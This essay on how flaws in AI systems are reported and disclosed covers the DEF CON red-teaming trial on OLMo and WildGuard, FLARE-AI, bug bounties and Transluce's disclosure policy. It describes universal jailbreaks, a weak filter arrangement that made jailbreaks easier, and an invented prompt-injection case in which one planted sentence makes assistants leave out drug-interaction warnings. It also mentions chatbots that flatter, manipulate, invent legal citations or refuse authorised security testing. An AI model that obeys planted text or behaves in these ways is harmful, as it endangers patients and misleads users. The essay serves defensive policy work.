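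The last part of the procedure deals with general-purpose models, which people use for things their developers never listed. If a use passes some threshold, such as a percentage of users or a number of deployments, the vendor would have to add it to the card, and people could then report flaws in how the model handles it. Reviews would take place every three or six months. In time, an independent body might keep a public list of common uses, as the CVE Program does for vulnerabilities.

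### Five errors in a thousand

Suppose that one of the malware detector's customers reports that it wrongly flagged 5 harmless files out of 1,000. The promised rate of 0.001 implies one error on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing five or more is approximately:

1 − exp(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

The five terms in the brackets correspond to zero, one, two, three and four errors. If the vendor's promise is true, a result this bad should turn up about once in 270 tests, so the customer seems to have a strong case.

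But the calculation assumes that the customer chose the 1,000 files at random and submitted all of them. Suppose the customer tested 10,000 files and the detector wrongly flagged ten, which matches the promised error rate. The customer could submit five of those ten together with 995 files that the detector handled correctly. The vendor would then receive the same evidence as before, 5 errors in 1,000, even though the detector works as promised.

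| How the customer arrived at the 1,000 files | Chance of being able to show 5 or more errors if the promise is true |
|---|---|
| Tested one random batch and submitted it | 0.4% |
| Tested 10 random batches and submitted the worst | 4% |
| Tested 100 random batches and submitted the worst | 31% |
| Tested 10,000 files and chose which to submit | 97% |

This can happen even if every customer is honest and the vendor's promise is true. If 100 customers each test one random batch and only those with bad results write in, the vendor has a 31 per cent chance of receiving at least one report.

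The errors may also not be independent. If the five flagged files are versions of the same program, the detector has arguably made one mistake five times. The files must be of the right kind too. The vendor's promise covered the data on a customer's own machines, so a thousand unusual programs downloaded from the internet could not show that it was false.

A vendor can exploit these doubts to dismiss a valid report, since it can nearly always claim that the reporter picked the samples. Cattell and colleagues would let the panel ask the vendor for data to support that claim. The panel could also order a new test on files that neither side had chosen, though 1,000 would be too few. Even if the true error rate were five times the promised one, a batch of that size would contain fewer than five errors about 44 per cent of the time. With 5,000 files, the panel could expect about 5 errors if the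 promise was true and about 25 if the rate was five times as high, a difference it could easily detect.

### The trial at DEF CON

AI Village tried out the procedure at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and on WildGuard, the filter meant to stop harmful requests and answers. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. This account comes from *To Err is AI* by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), most of whom, including Cattell, had helped to build the model or run the event.

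Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor. They paid a bounty when a report showed that the model card had to change. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, appeals went to the event's organisers. The trial therefore did little to test the independent panel, the part of the proposal that vendors have most reason to resist.

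The judges sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. Typically a participant had found one prompt that made the model misbehave in a way everyone already knew about. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that this proves little, because if a model behaves properly 99 per cent of the time, a person trying prompts at random will find a failure after about 100 attempts on average. The judges wanted evidence that a whole class of prompts would make the model misbehave.

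They changed the payments after half a day. The payment for a report that required a change to the card rose from $50 to $500, and a single prompt that violated the card now earned $50. After paying more than 20 of the smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, the judges stopped accepting jailbreaks for $50 because participants could produce them in bulk. One security engineer was annoyed first by the refusal of single prompts and then by the new restriction on jailbreaks. But he kept going, learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

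Other participants also learned during the event. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley recalls asking at the model creators' table what a model card was. Farley then resubmitted a report with nine more prompts, the percentage of incorrect responses, and the part of the card that those responses contradicted. It is encouraging that hackers could learn this in a weekend, but they needed a room full of experts to teach them. McGregor and colleagues say that the event would have failed without this in-person help, which would be hard to provide to people who submit reports online.

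The event's software dealt with part of the selection problem by recording every prompt and answer. The judges could see a participant's unsuccessful attempts as well as the successful ones, and in several cases spot checks showed that the data did not support the argument. But the log covered only what people did on the platform, and because OLMo is open, a participant could have searched for failures on another computer and entered only the prompts that worked. The software also gave participants no way to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues consider such marking the most useful feature a future event could add, since nobody can calculate an error rate until someone has decided which answers are errors.

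Those decisions were often difficult. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it or on the user's country, since some religious images are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The judges had to consult legal experts and find out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. They probably managed to judge everything only because the participants had similar backgrounds and most of them attacked the filter.

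The trial found a weakness that tests of the model alone would have missed. The organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo so that, when the filter spotted a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. The judges had expected the system to insert a fixed refusal, and discovered otherwise only while working through the reports. The arrangement actually used was weaker and made jailbreaks easier. The finding supports the idea that a card should describe the whole system.

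In another case, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong and some of it made up. Its model card implied that it was suitable for any common use. The vendor team responded by adding a statement that OLMo was not meant for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. I expect a smaller effect, since few people who ask a chatbot a legal question have read its model card, and OLMo would still answer them.

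### When the vendor writes a vague card

The legal advice case also shows the weakest part of the proposal. If a flaw is a departure from the card, a vendor can avoid flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the one for a model from the French company Mistral, which they call sparse and too incomplete for their procedure. They accept that Mistral meant its model for others to build systems on. Even so, under their rules Meta would be open to more reports because its card is more thorough.

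The trial could not show how vendors would respond to this incentive, because its organisers wanted reports. They deliberately wrote claims into the model card that no model could live up to, and they paid people to disprove them. A company worried about lawsuits or its reputation would write a very different card.

Software makers can already defend themselves by pointing to their documentation. According to the database Vulners, a numbering authority withdrew CVE-2026-35022, which concerned Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, because the tool's help text described the behaviour and warned people to use the relevant mode only in directories they trusted. This defence is reasonable when a warning is specific and appears where users will see it, but a general statement that a chatbot may be wrong about anything would excuse far more.

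Cattell and colleagues reply that the rule on common use would bring popular uses into scope even if the vendor had not planned for them. They add that if a report fell outside the card but concerned a common use, the panel could assess the harm, recommend a change to the card, or decide that the public should know.

These replies would stop a vendor from ignoring what most of its customers do, but they leave three gaps. The vendor holds the figures on how people use its model, and at first it would also identify the common uses. A percentage threshold can miss many people. If 0.5 per cent of a chatbot's 200 million users ask it about drug doses, a threshold of 1 per cent would leave out a million people. Adding a use to the card also does not set a standard for how well the model must perform at it. If the vendor lists legal advice but gives no error rate, a reporter who finds 5 wrong answers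 in 1,000 has nothing to compare them with.

The panel could fill the last gap by applying its own standard, and Cattell and colleagues allow it to consider industry norms. It would then be both setting the standard and judging whether the vendor had met it, which needs more authority than a voluntary scheme is likely to have. Longpre and colleagues' later definition also counts violations of implicit policies as flaws, so a vendor could not keep a behaviour from counting as a flaw simply by leaving the policy unstated. Someone would still have to decide what the implicit policy was, for example whether a chatbot that answers legal questions should be as reliable as a lawyer or only as a web search.

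## One report for many developers: the 2025 proposal, bug bounties and FLARE-AI

Cattell and colleagues designed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for one reporter, one vendor and one model card, but many AI flaws affect more than one vendor. Companies build products on other companies' models, so a fault in one model can reappear in dozens of services. Rival models also tend to share weaknesses, probably because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request.

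Flaws like these are harder to deal with than the PHP flaws, for which PHP's developers could write one fix for everyone who ran PHP. Three AI developers whose models share a flaw have no common code to repair, so each must confirm the flaw in its own model and find its own remedy. The first to announce a fix also gives attackers something to try on the other two models.

### The proposal of March 2025

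In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 33 co-authors proposed a way to handle such flaws. They wanted a standard format for flaw reports, so that a person could send one report to several companies, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer affected by the flaw. They also wanted AI companies to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith.

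Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces these ideas to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. Participants included people from the university's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which already coordinates reports of software flaws.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, call the proposal an important starting point but think it lacks a way to combine reports over months to find out how a product treats its users in general. Disclosure systems only collect individual reports, and bug bounties usually close them one at a time. The criticism is reasonable if the reports come from ordinary users, each with one bad experience. It matters less for a researcher who already has a repeatable demonstration and only needs to get it to the right companies.

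### Twelve places to send a report

Getting a report to the right companies is difficult. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems in their 2026 paper. Some belong to AI developers, some to security coordinators and some to databases of AI failures. One, a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has no public form, and a few governments use it internally.

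| System | Accepts reports about | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI security form | Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
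| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, and all three are in the table.

A short form is easier to complete, but it may leave out what the recipient needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product to fix a problem. They sometimes need to know the country too, because different laws apply. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or provide an open text box and rely on the reporter to include the rest.

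Eight of the 12, including the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. This is not surprising, because a developer that warns a rival helps that rival and admits a weakness of its own.

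Longpre and colleagues grouped the defects they found into five problems:

1. People cannot easily find the right channel or learn what will happen to their report.
2. Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and classifies harms differently.
3. The forms collect inconsistent information and miss details that would help the recipient.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who need them.
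5. Few systems tell people what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to had not heard of the OpenAI and Anthropic channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or CISA. Some researchers simply post jailbreaks on social media. The fifth problem mainly concerns child sexual abuse material, which some image models can produce. Someone who saves such an image as evidence, or attaches it to a report, may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues credited only the AI Incident Database with giving guidance on this.

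*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Most people would probably send only one report.

### What AI companies pay for

Companies can reward people for reporting flaws. Google's bug bounty covers attacks on the security and privacy of its AI products, including prompt injection and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three for the bounty, and it sends complaints about harmful content to other channels. OpenAI's bounty, run by the company Bugcrowd, focuses mainly on security holes in ChatGPT and in the interface that other companies' software uses. OpenAI has a separate form for reporting objectionable content.

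Anthropic takes reports of security holes through HackerOne, another bounty company. In 2024 it expanded a second bounty, for failures of its models' safeguards, but only invited researchers could take part. Bias, misinformation and unfair treatment generally fall outside all these programmes. Longpre and colleagues also cite a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies by Piao, Li and Woods, which found that many vendors had no clearly defined channel.

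Besides any wish to save money, companies have a practical reason to pay only for security holes. Paying per bug works when both sides can agree on what counts as one bug. If a researcher shows that an attacker can read other customers' conversations, the company can repeat the attack, pay whoever reported it first, reject later reports as duplicates and close the hole. Jailbreaks are much harder to count, because one weakness may yield a thousand prompts that differ by a few words. A company that paid for each prompt would pay for the same weakness many times, as the judges at DEF CON found.

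Bias is difficult to reward with a bounty because no single answer proves it. A researcher may need to run hundreds of tests to show that a hiring model marks down one group, without knowing beforehand whether there will be anything to sell. Flattery and subtle misinformation are hard to price because, as academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out, they can look minor in one conversation but become severe across a whole society. A bounty that pays according to the damage shown in a single report would pay almost nothing for such a finding.

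Some organisations have paid people to report behavioural flaws. Twitter offered a bounty for reports of harms caused by the program that cropped users' pictures, and Queer in AI ran one for reports of bias against queer people. Each covered a narrow subject that its judges could study beforehand. A permanent bounty for anything objectionable that a chatbot might write would need judges for every subject people discuss with chatbots.

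### When reports cost almost nothing to write

AI has also caused problems for ordinary security bounties, where paying per bug used to work well. On average a submission earns:

profit per report = chance that it is valid × payment − cost of writing it

Suppose someone has an AI model write reports for $1 each, and one in 100 describes a real flaw worth $250. The average profit is $1.50 per report, so the sender earns more by submitting as many as possible. The company has to read them all, and at half an hour each, its staff would spend 50 hours finding one minor flaw. These figures are invented, but the incentive is real and grows as reports get cheaper to write.

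In August 2026 Leong, in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, described such a flood at Apple. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, had announced its response the month before. It first asked researchers to submit a working demonstration with each report, and GitHub told them that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. Then it changed what it pays. The new rates apply to reports filed from 27 July 2026:

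| Severity of flaw | Public payment | Payment to invited researchers | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub used to pay any member of the public $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, and that it cut public payments by at least half at every level.

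GitHub (2026) also allows only four initial submissions from people who do not yet have a good enough record on HackerOne. This should deter mass submission far more than it deters skilled newcomers. Someone whose reports are valid 1 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of submitting at least one valid report in four tries, compared with about 94 per cent for someone whose reports are valid half the time. The limit works only if people cannot open new accounts when they reach it.

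These rules suit people who find flaws for a living and can build up a record. They do less for an ordinary user who discovers one serious problem and never reports another. Four submissions are plenty for that person, but GitHub promises its fastest responses to invited researchers. An AI company that copied these rules for behavioural flaws would give priority to professionals, although many chatbot failures affect people who are not looking for flaws.

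### Legal risk and safe harbor

Companies may also sue outside researchers or close their accounts, which stops the research. Terms of use often forbid people to get around a model's safeguards or work out how it was built, and testing for flaws can involve both. American researchers must also consider laws against unauthorised access to computers and against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office allows exceptions to the rules on locks, but Longpre and colleagues call these exceptions limited.

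An early version of their own reporting form had a field labelled "Policy violations", where the reporter could say which of the company's rules the AI had broken. Some of the people consulted were wary of the label because they thought it read like a confession that the reporter had broken the rules, so it was changed to "Potential policy violations".

A company's safe harbor promise normally covers good-faith research that follows the rules of its disclosure programme. If the programme leaves out bias or jailbreaks, someone who studies them may have no clear promise to rely on, even if they don't want a payment. The promise also binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests the same attack on three developers' models needs three promises. None of them can stop a public prosecutor from bringing charges or make it lawful to keep illegal images.

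Lawmakers could give wider protection, but American states have so far not done so for the growing group of researchers who use AI to test other systems, as the firms that found the PHP flaws did. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced AI model. This finding has little bearing on people who test the AI models themselves.

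The bills also don't make these researchers liable for anything. Disclose.io, which campaigns on behalf of security researchers, is worried about an indirect effect. The laws require large developers to plan against catastrophes, including cyberattacks that kill more than 50 or 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No authorised test comes close to that, but a developer trying to comply may refuse any request that resembles hacking, without checking whether the user has permission to test the system. Disclose.io labels this an inference and acknowledges that AI companies refused such requests before the bills existed.

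Disclose.io likes Connecticut's wording best. The state's law defines a cyberattack as damaging access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so an authorised test does not count. But the definition only removes such tests from the risks a developer must plan for. The developer may still treat the tester as an attacker and block the account.

### How FLARE-AI works

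FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build two parts of the 2025 proposal, the standard report and the means of routing it. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as coordinators, academics and people who run incident databases. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

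The people who find flaws wanted a short form, and the people who receive reports wanted a long one. FLARE-AI requires only six pieces of information and asks for more when earlier answers make it relevant. It begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If a report involves abuse material, FLARE-AI does not accept it and tells the person which authorities to contact. Otherwise, it uses the person's answers about harm and bad intentions to sort the report into one of four types: incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, so reporters do not need to know these terms.

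The form requires six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system concerned, the kind of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. The form can expand to about 30 fields, including test results, steps to reproduce the problem and supporting files. It also asks whether the reporter has published the flaw or intends to. Recipients said they need this to decide what to handle first, but among existing forms only CERT/CC's and Google's asked for it. Reporters rate severity separately for the individual and for society, which makes a problem like flattery more likely to get attention.

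FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. When the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI selects the model's developer and suitable coordinators and databases, and the reporter decides which of them receive the file. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it doesn't build up a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

Sending a report to more organisations still makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 6 per cent with three recipients and 22 per cent with twelve. That risk might be too high for an attack that criminals could use the same day. A leak would matter much less for a biased hiring model, because the people affected would gain more from knowing about the flaw than anyone would from exploiting it.

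Sending everyone a copy also leaves the developers to agree on when to publish. A coordinator can help with this, and FLARE-AI can pass reports to the system CERT/CC uses for software flaws. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers and the companies that use their models. Carnegie Mellon University says the staff can also issue CVE numbers. Many behavioural flaws would not qualify for one under the current rules, but the staff could still bring the companies together.

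Anyone can file a report with FLARE-AI. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) mentions chatbots that write malware, leak personal information or trigger delusional thinking. Such open reporting could bring the same flood of submissions that GitHub had to deal with. FLARE-AI pays nothing, which removes one motive for mass submission, but each worthless report could waste the time of several organisations. If ten recipients each spent 15 minutes on one, they would lose two and a half hours in total. Security researchers warned the designers about near-identical reports and suggested using software to detect those with the same meaning.

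Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps companies sort and fix them faster, and they leave this to future research. Trials of early versions revealed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers corrected, but the participants were experts who had agreed to help. A better test would follow flaws known to affect several models and record how many of those models' developers heard about each flaw and how long they took to act.

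### One flaw in three models

In an invented case, a pharmacist uses an AI assistant to summarise notes about patients' medicines. She notices that when the notes include the sentence "Interactions already reviewed", the summary often leaves out warnings about drugs that are dangerous together. She writes 200 fictional sets of notes, each containing a dangerous combination, and runs them through three developers' assistants with and without the sentence.

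| Assistant | Warning missing without the sentence | Warning missing with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 of 200 (2%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Developer B | 6 of 200 (3%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Developer C | 4 of 200 (2%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The sentence could easily appear in real notes by accident. A dishonest supplement seller could also slip it into a leaflet that patients ask an assistant to summarise.

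With today's channels, the pharmacist first has to find out where to send her report. Developer A has a security bounty and a form for harmful content. She chooses the bounty, and two weeks later A tells her that problems with a model's output are out of scope. Developer B treats the sentence as prompt injection and accepts her report. Developer C has a general address for safety problems, but nobody answers her.

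B corrects its assistant after a month and publishes a short account of the flaw. Anyone who reads it can try the sentence on A's and C's assistants, where it still works. Nobody tells a fourth company, which sells hospital software based on A's model, because the pharmacist doesn't know the software exists and A has closed her report. She could have reported the flaw to CERT/CC, which accepts reports about any company's products, but like many AI researchers she had never heard of it.

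On FLARE-AI, she answers that she knows of no harm so far, that someone could misuse the flaw, and that it involves no abuse material. Her report becomes a vulnerability report. She names the three models, completes the required fields and attaches her results. FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the three developers, CERT/CC and a public database. She removes the database from the list for now because the flaw has no fix yet.

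If all the recipients were connected, the three developers would receive the same evidence on the same day. Developer A could still reject the report, but CERT/CC would have it too. Its staff could repeat her tests, look for other products built on the three models, find the hospital software, and ask all four companies to agree on a publication date. With the version released in July 2026, she would have had to write the report only once, but she would probably have had to download it and send it to some of the companies herself.

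FLARE-AI could not force A to treat the problem as a flaw or C to reply. C might say that a missing warning in 15 per cent of unusual cases is acceptable, and the form has no standard for judging that. If A's terms of use forbid such tests, a report with her name on it gives A evidence that she broke them. She could leave her name out, but then A and CERT/CC could not ask her questions.

### Who might stand behind it

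When FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and said they were working to connect more. The link to CERT/CC is the most valuable so far, because its staff's job is to contact the affected companies.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that a new industry alliance also planned to collect reports of AI incidents, notify the affected parties and look for failures that recur among its members. Its membership had grown from about two dozen to more than 120 organisations in roughly a week, including Visa, Intel and BlackRock but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Companies that use AI could warn one another through the alliance, but they would still depend on the developers to change the models.

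The US government might provide some of the missing authority. On 18 June 2026 three members of Congress from both parties introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. Under the bill, NIST, the US standards institute, would set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, one of the sponsors, compares the programme with NIST's existing database of software vulnerabilities.

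Ross then offered a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which defines an AI flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues do. Under this text, NIST would work with companies, academics and civil society groups to agree on terms, ways of ranking flaws, and norms for publishing them. The agency would also create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and report to Congress within three years.

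This would give a common report format official support and a permanent host, though NIST has struggled to keep up with its software database. The revised text does not require developers to answer a report or fix a flaw, and it gives no legal protection to people who send reports. The bill may not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

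## Transluce's disclosure policy: when advance secrecy helps

Someone who has reported a flaw to the right companies still has to decide when to tell everyone else. The pharmacist in the invented case kept her results out of a public database because the flaw had no fix yet, but other pharmacists would have kept trusting the summaries in the meantime. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has to make this choice about its own findings. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, has one rule for security holes and another for bad behaviour.

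### The two categories

Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if testers can reproduce it and it meets three conditions: people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible for the developer. Most such flaws are conventional security holes, but Transluce also includes a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, including universal jailbreaks. These fit the definition awkwardly because a developer can block known prompts and still miss the next variation.

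Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is already in public use, it normally publishes within 60 days, rather than the customary 90. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw, which AI companies rarely do for one another.

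Behavioural flaws make up most of what Transluce finds. They include sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), manipulation, deception, the sexual grooming of minors and extremism. Here Transluce promises developers no advance notice. It decides case by case whether to give notice, and whether to publish at all, after considering three questions:

1. Does a specific fix exist that the developer could feasibly make, or is the flaw an unsolved scientific problem?
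2. Is the developer likely to make the fix within a reasonable period of notice?
3. Would silence during that period protect the public or harm it?

To answer the second question, Transluce has to predict what a company will do, and the company's handling of earlier reports is probably the best guide. The third question matters most. People who ran PHP could do little about an unfixed flaw except take their websites offline, whereas someone who learns that a chatbot is manipulative can stop using it that day.

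### What secrecy gains and costs

The harm a flaw does before the developer repairs it is roughly:

harm before the fix = people harmed per day × days until the fix

Publishing a flaw can change both the daily harm it causes and the time the developer takes to fix it. The daily harm rises if attackers learn a new method and falls if users protect themselves. Publication may also embarrass the developer into working faster.

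Suppose that a few attackers know about a data leak and harm 10 people a day while it stays secret. Publication would raise that to 950 a day, even after some users close their accounts. Suppose also that a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions harms 40 people a day, and that a public warning would spare five of them. With these invented figures, the totals are:

| Flaw | Secret, fixed after 60 days | Published at once, fixed after 60 days | Published at once, fixed after 10 days |
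|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 600 people harmed | 57,000 | 9,500 |
| Chatbot that encourages delusions | 2,400 | 2,100 | 350 |

Once the leak was public, the developer would have to close it within about 15 hours to keep the total below 600. For the chatbot, publication helps even if the developer works no faster, provided the warning reaches people who will act on it. If publication protected nobody and put no pressure on the developer, the total would be the same as under secrecy.

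### Three examples

An assistant that an attacker can trick into revealing other customers' stored conversations clearly has a security vulnerability, so Transluce would tell the developer privately. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, one repair immediately protects everybody and removes the main reason for secrecy. Secrecy still harms customers whose conversations have already leaked, because they don't know that they need to protect themselves. Transluce sets no shorter time limit for flaws that attackers are already using, although Anthropic publishes those after seven days.

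Advance secrecy is harder to justify when the flaw is that a chatbot encourages delusions. Its developer might be able to restore an earlier version within days, or might have to retrain the model without knowing whether that will work. Attackers would gain little from the news, since users run into the problem just by talking to the chatbot, but relatives and doctors could watch for signs of trouble. Drug regulators likewise warn patients about a side effect without waiting for a safer drug. Transluce's tests therefore support early publication, with personal details removed from any quoted conversations.

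The hardest case of the three is a model with public weights that gives usable help with making a biological weapon. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Because no feasible fix exists, the flaw does not meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability. Disclosing it after a 60-day deadline would only teach more people how to misuse the model.

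Transluce has an exception for this situation. It may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially if nobody can patch the system, and it may give developers and hosting companies details that it keeps from the public. A hosting company could then remove the download, and the developer could test its next model before releasing it. Transluce might withhold the prompts and tell the public only that the model had failed a safety test, but an attacker would still learn which model to download.

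The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* takes a similar approach. According to a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it argues for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold details that could help someone make a weapon.

### Other exceptions

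Transluce may keep some of its test prompts secret even after publishing a flaw, so it can check later whether the developer's repair works.

Transluce may also give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Advance notice would give such a company time to threaten a lawsuit or close accounts before anyone else had seen the findings. The exception also gives developers a reason to offer safe harbor. But if Transluce published a serious security hole without notice, customers would suffer for the developer's conduct, so the exception is easier to justify for behavioural flaws than for security holes.

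The exception for binding agreements could weaken the policy most. An evaluator may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to test an unreleased model. Transluce says it will try to follow the spirit of its policy within such agreements, but a developer could still use a contract to require silence for much longer than 60 days.

### The standard behind the policy

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent AI evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued the standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its own *Governance* page. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also bases its published practices on AEF-1.

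When an evaluator publishes its disclosure policy, outsiders can check whether it followed the policy. This is easy if the policy sets a 60-day limit and much harder if it relies on case-by-case judgement, which also leaves more room for pressure from developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's checks on conflicts of interest miss recent employment and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. An evaluator that wants a company to invite it back has a reason to accept a long delay.

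The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks AI companies to choose evaluators that keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. Those conditions would prevent a formal veto, but evaluators would still want to be invited back. Transluce could reduce the resulting suspicion by publishing each behavioural flaw with the date it told the developer and its reason for any delay.

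### The developers' case for notice

Developers have good reasons to want advance notice of behavioural flaws too. An evaluator may have tested an old version of a model, or used a connection that lacked some of the safeguards ordinary users get. The developer can often spot such a mistake quickly, and a false alarm might drive people from a safer product to a worse one. Notice also gives a company time to prepare help for distressed users before the news breaks.

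People can also exploit some behavioural flaws. If a particular phrasing makes a chatbot produce messages for grooming children, publishing that phrasing would help abusers. Transluce counts grooming as a behavioural topic, but the answer to its third question would be a reason to withhold the phrasing.

These arguments support a short fact-checking period, perhaps a week, more than an embargo that lasts until the developer has a fix. A developer can point out an error in days, but retraining may take months and still fail, and users would not know about the risk in the meantime. Publication also informs the developer, so for most behavioural flaws the developer can start on a repair just as soon without a long embargo.

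Developers can ask a lot of researchers when they set the terms of disclosure. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers safe harbor to researchers who, among other conditions, keep their findings confidential until the company has agreed on disclosure. The company applies this condition only to security flaws. If developers extended it to behavioural flaws, a company could delay bad news about its chatbot by not agreeing to a disclosure date.

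### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Transluce's tests assume that a developer can fix its own system, but some weaknesses that AI companies find are in mathematics that many other organisations rely on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public.

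They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they did not name the affected algorithms. They urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and said it did not share these weaknesses.

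Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped cryptographers at little risk to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the internet was already changing its algorithms and people could test the new ones before relying on them.

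For the December findings, Transluce's first question has an encouraging answer, because replacement algorithms already exist. The answer to the second is discouraging, because a 60-day embargo would end long before most users were safe. A great many organisations must install the replacements, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 for their own systems.

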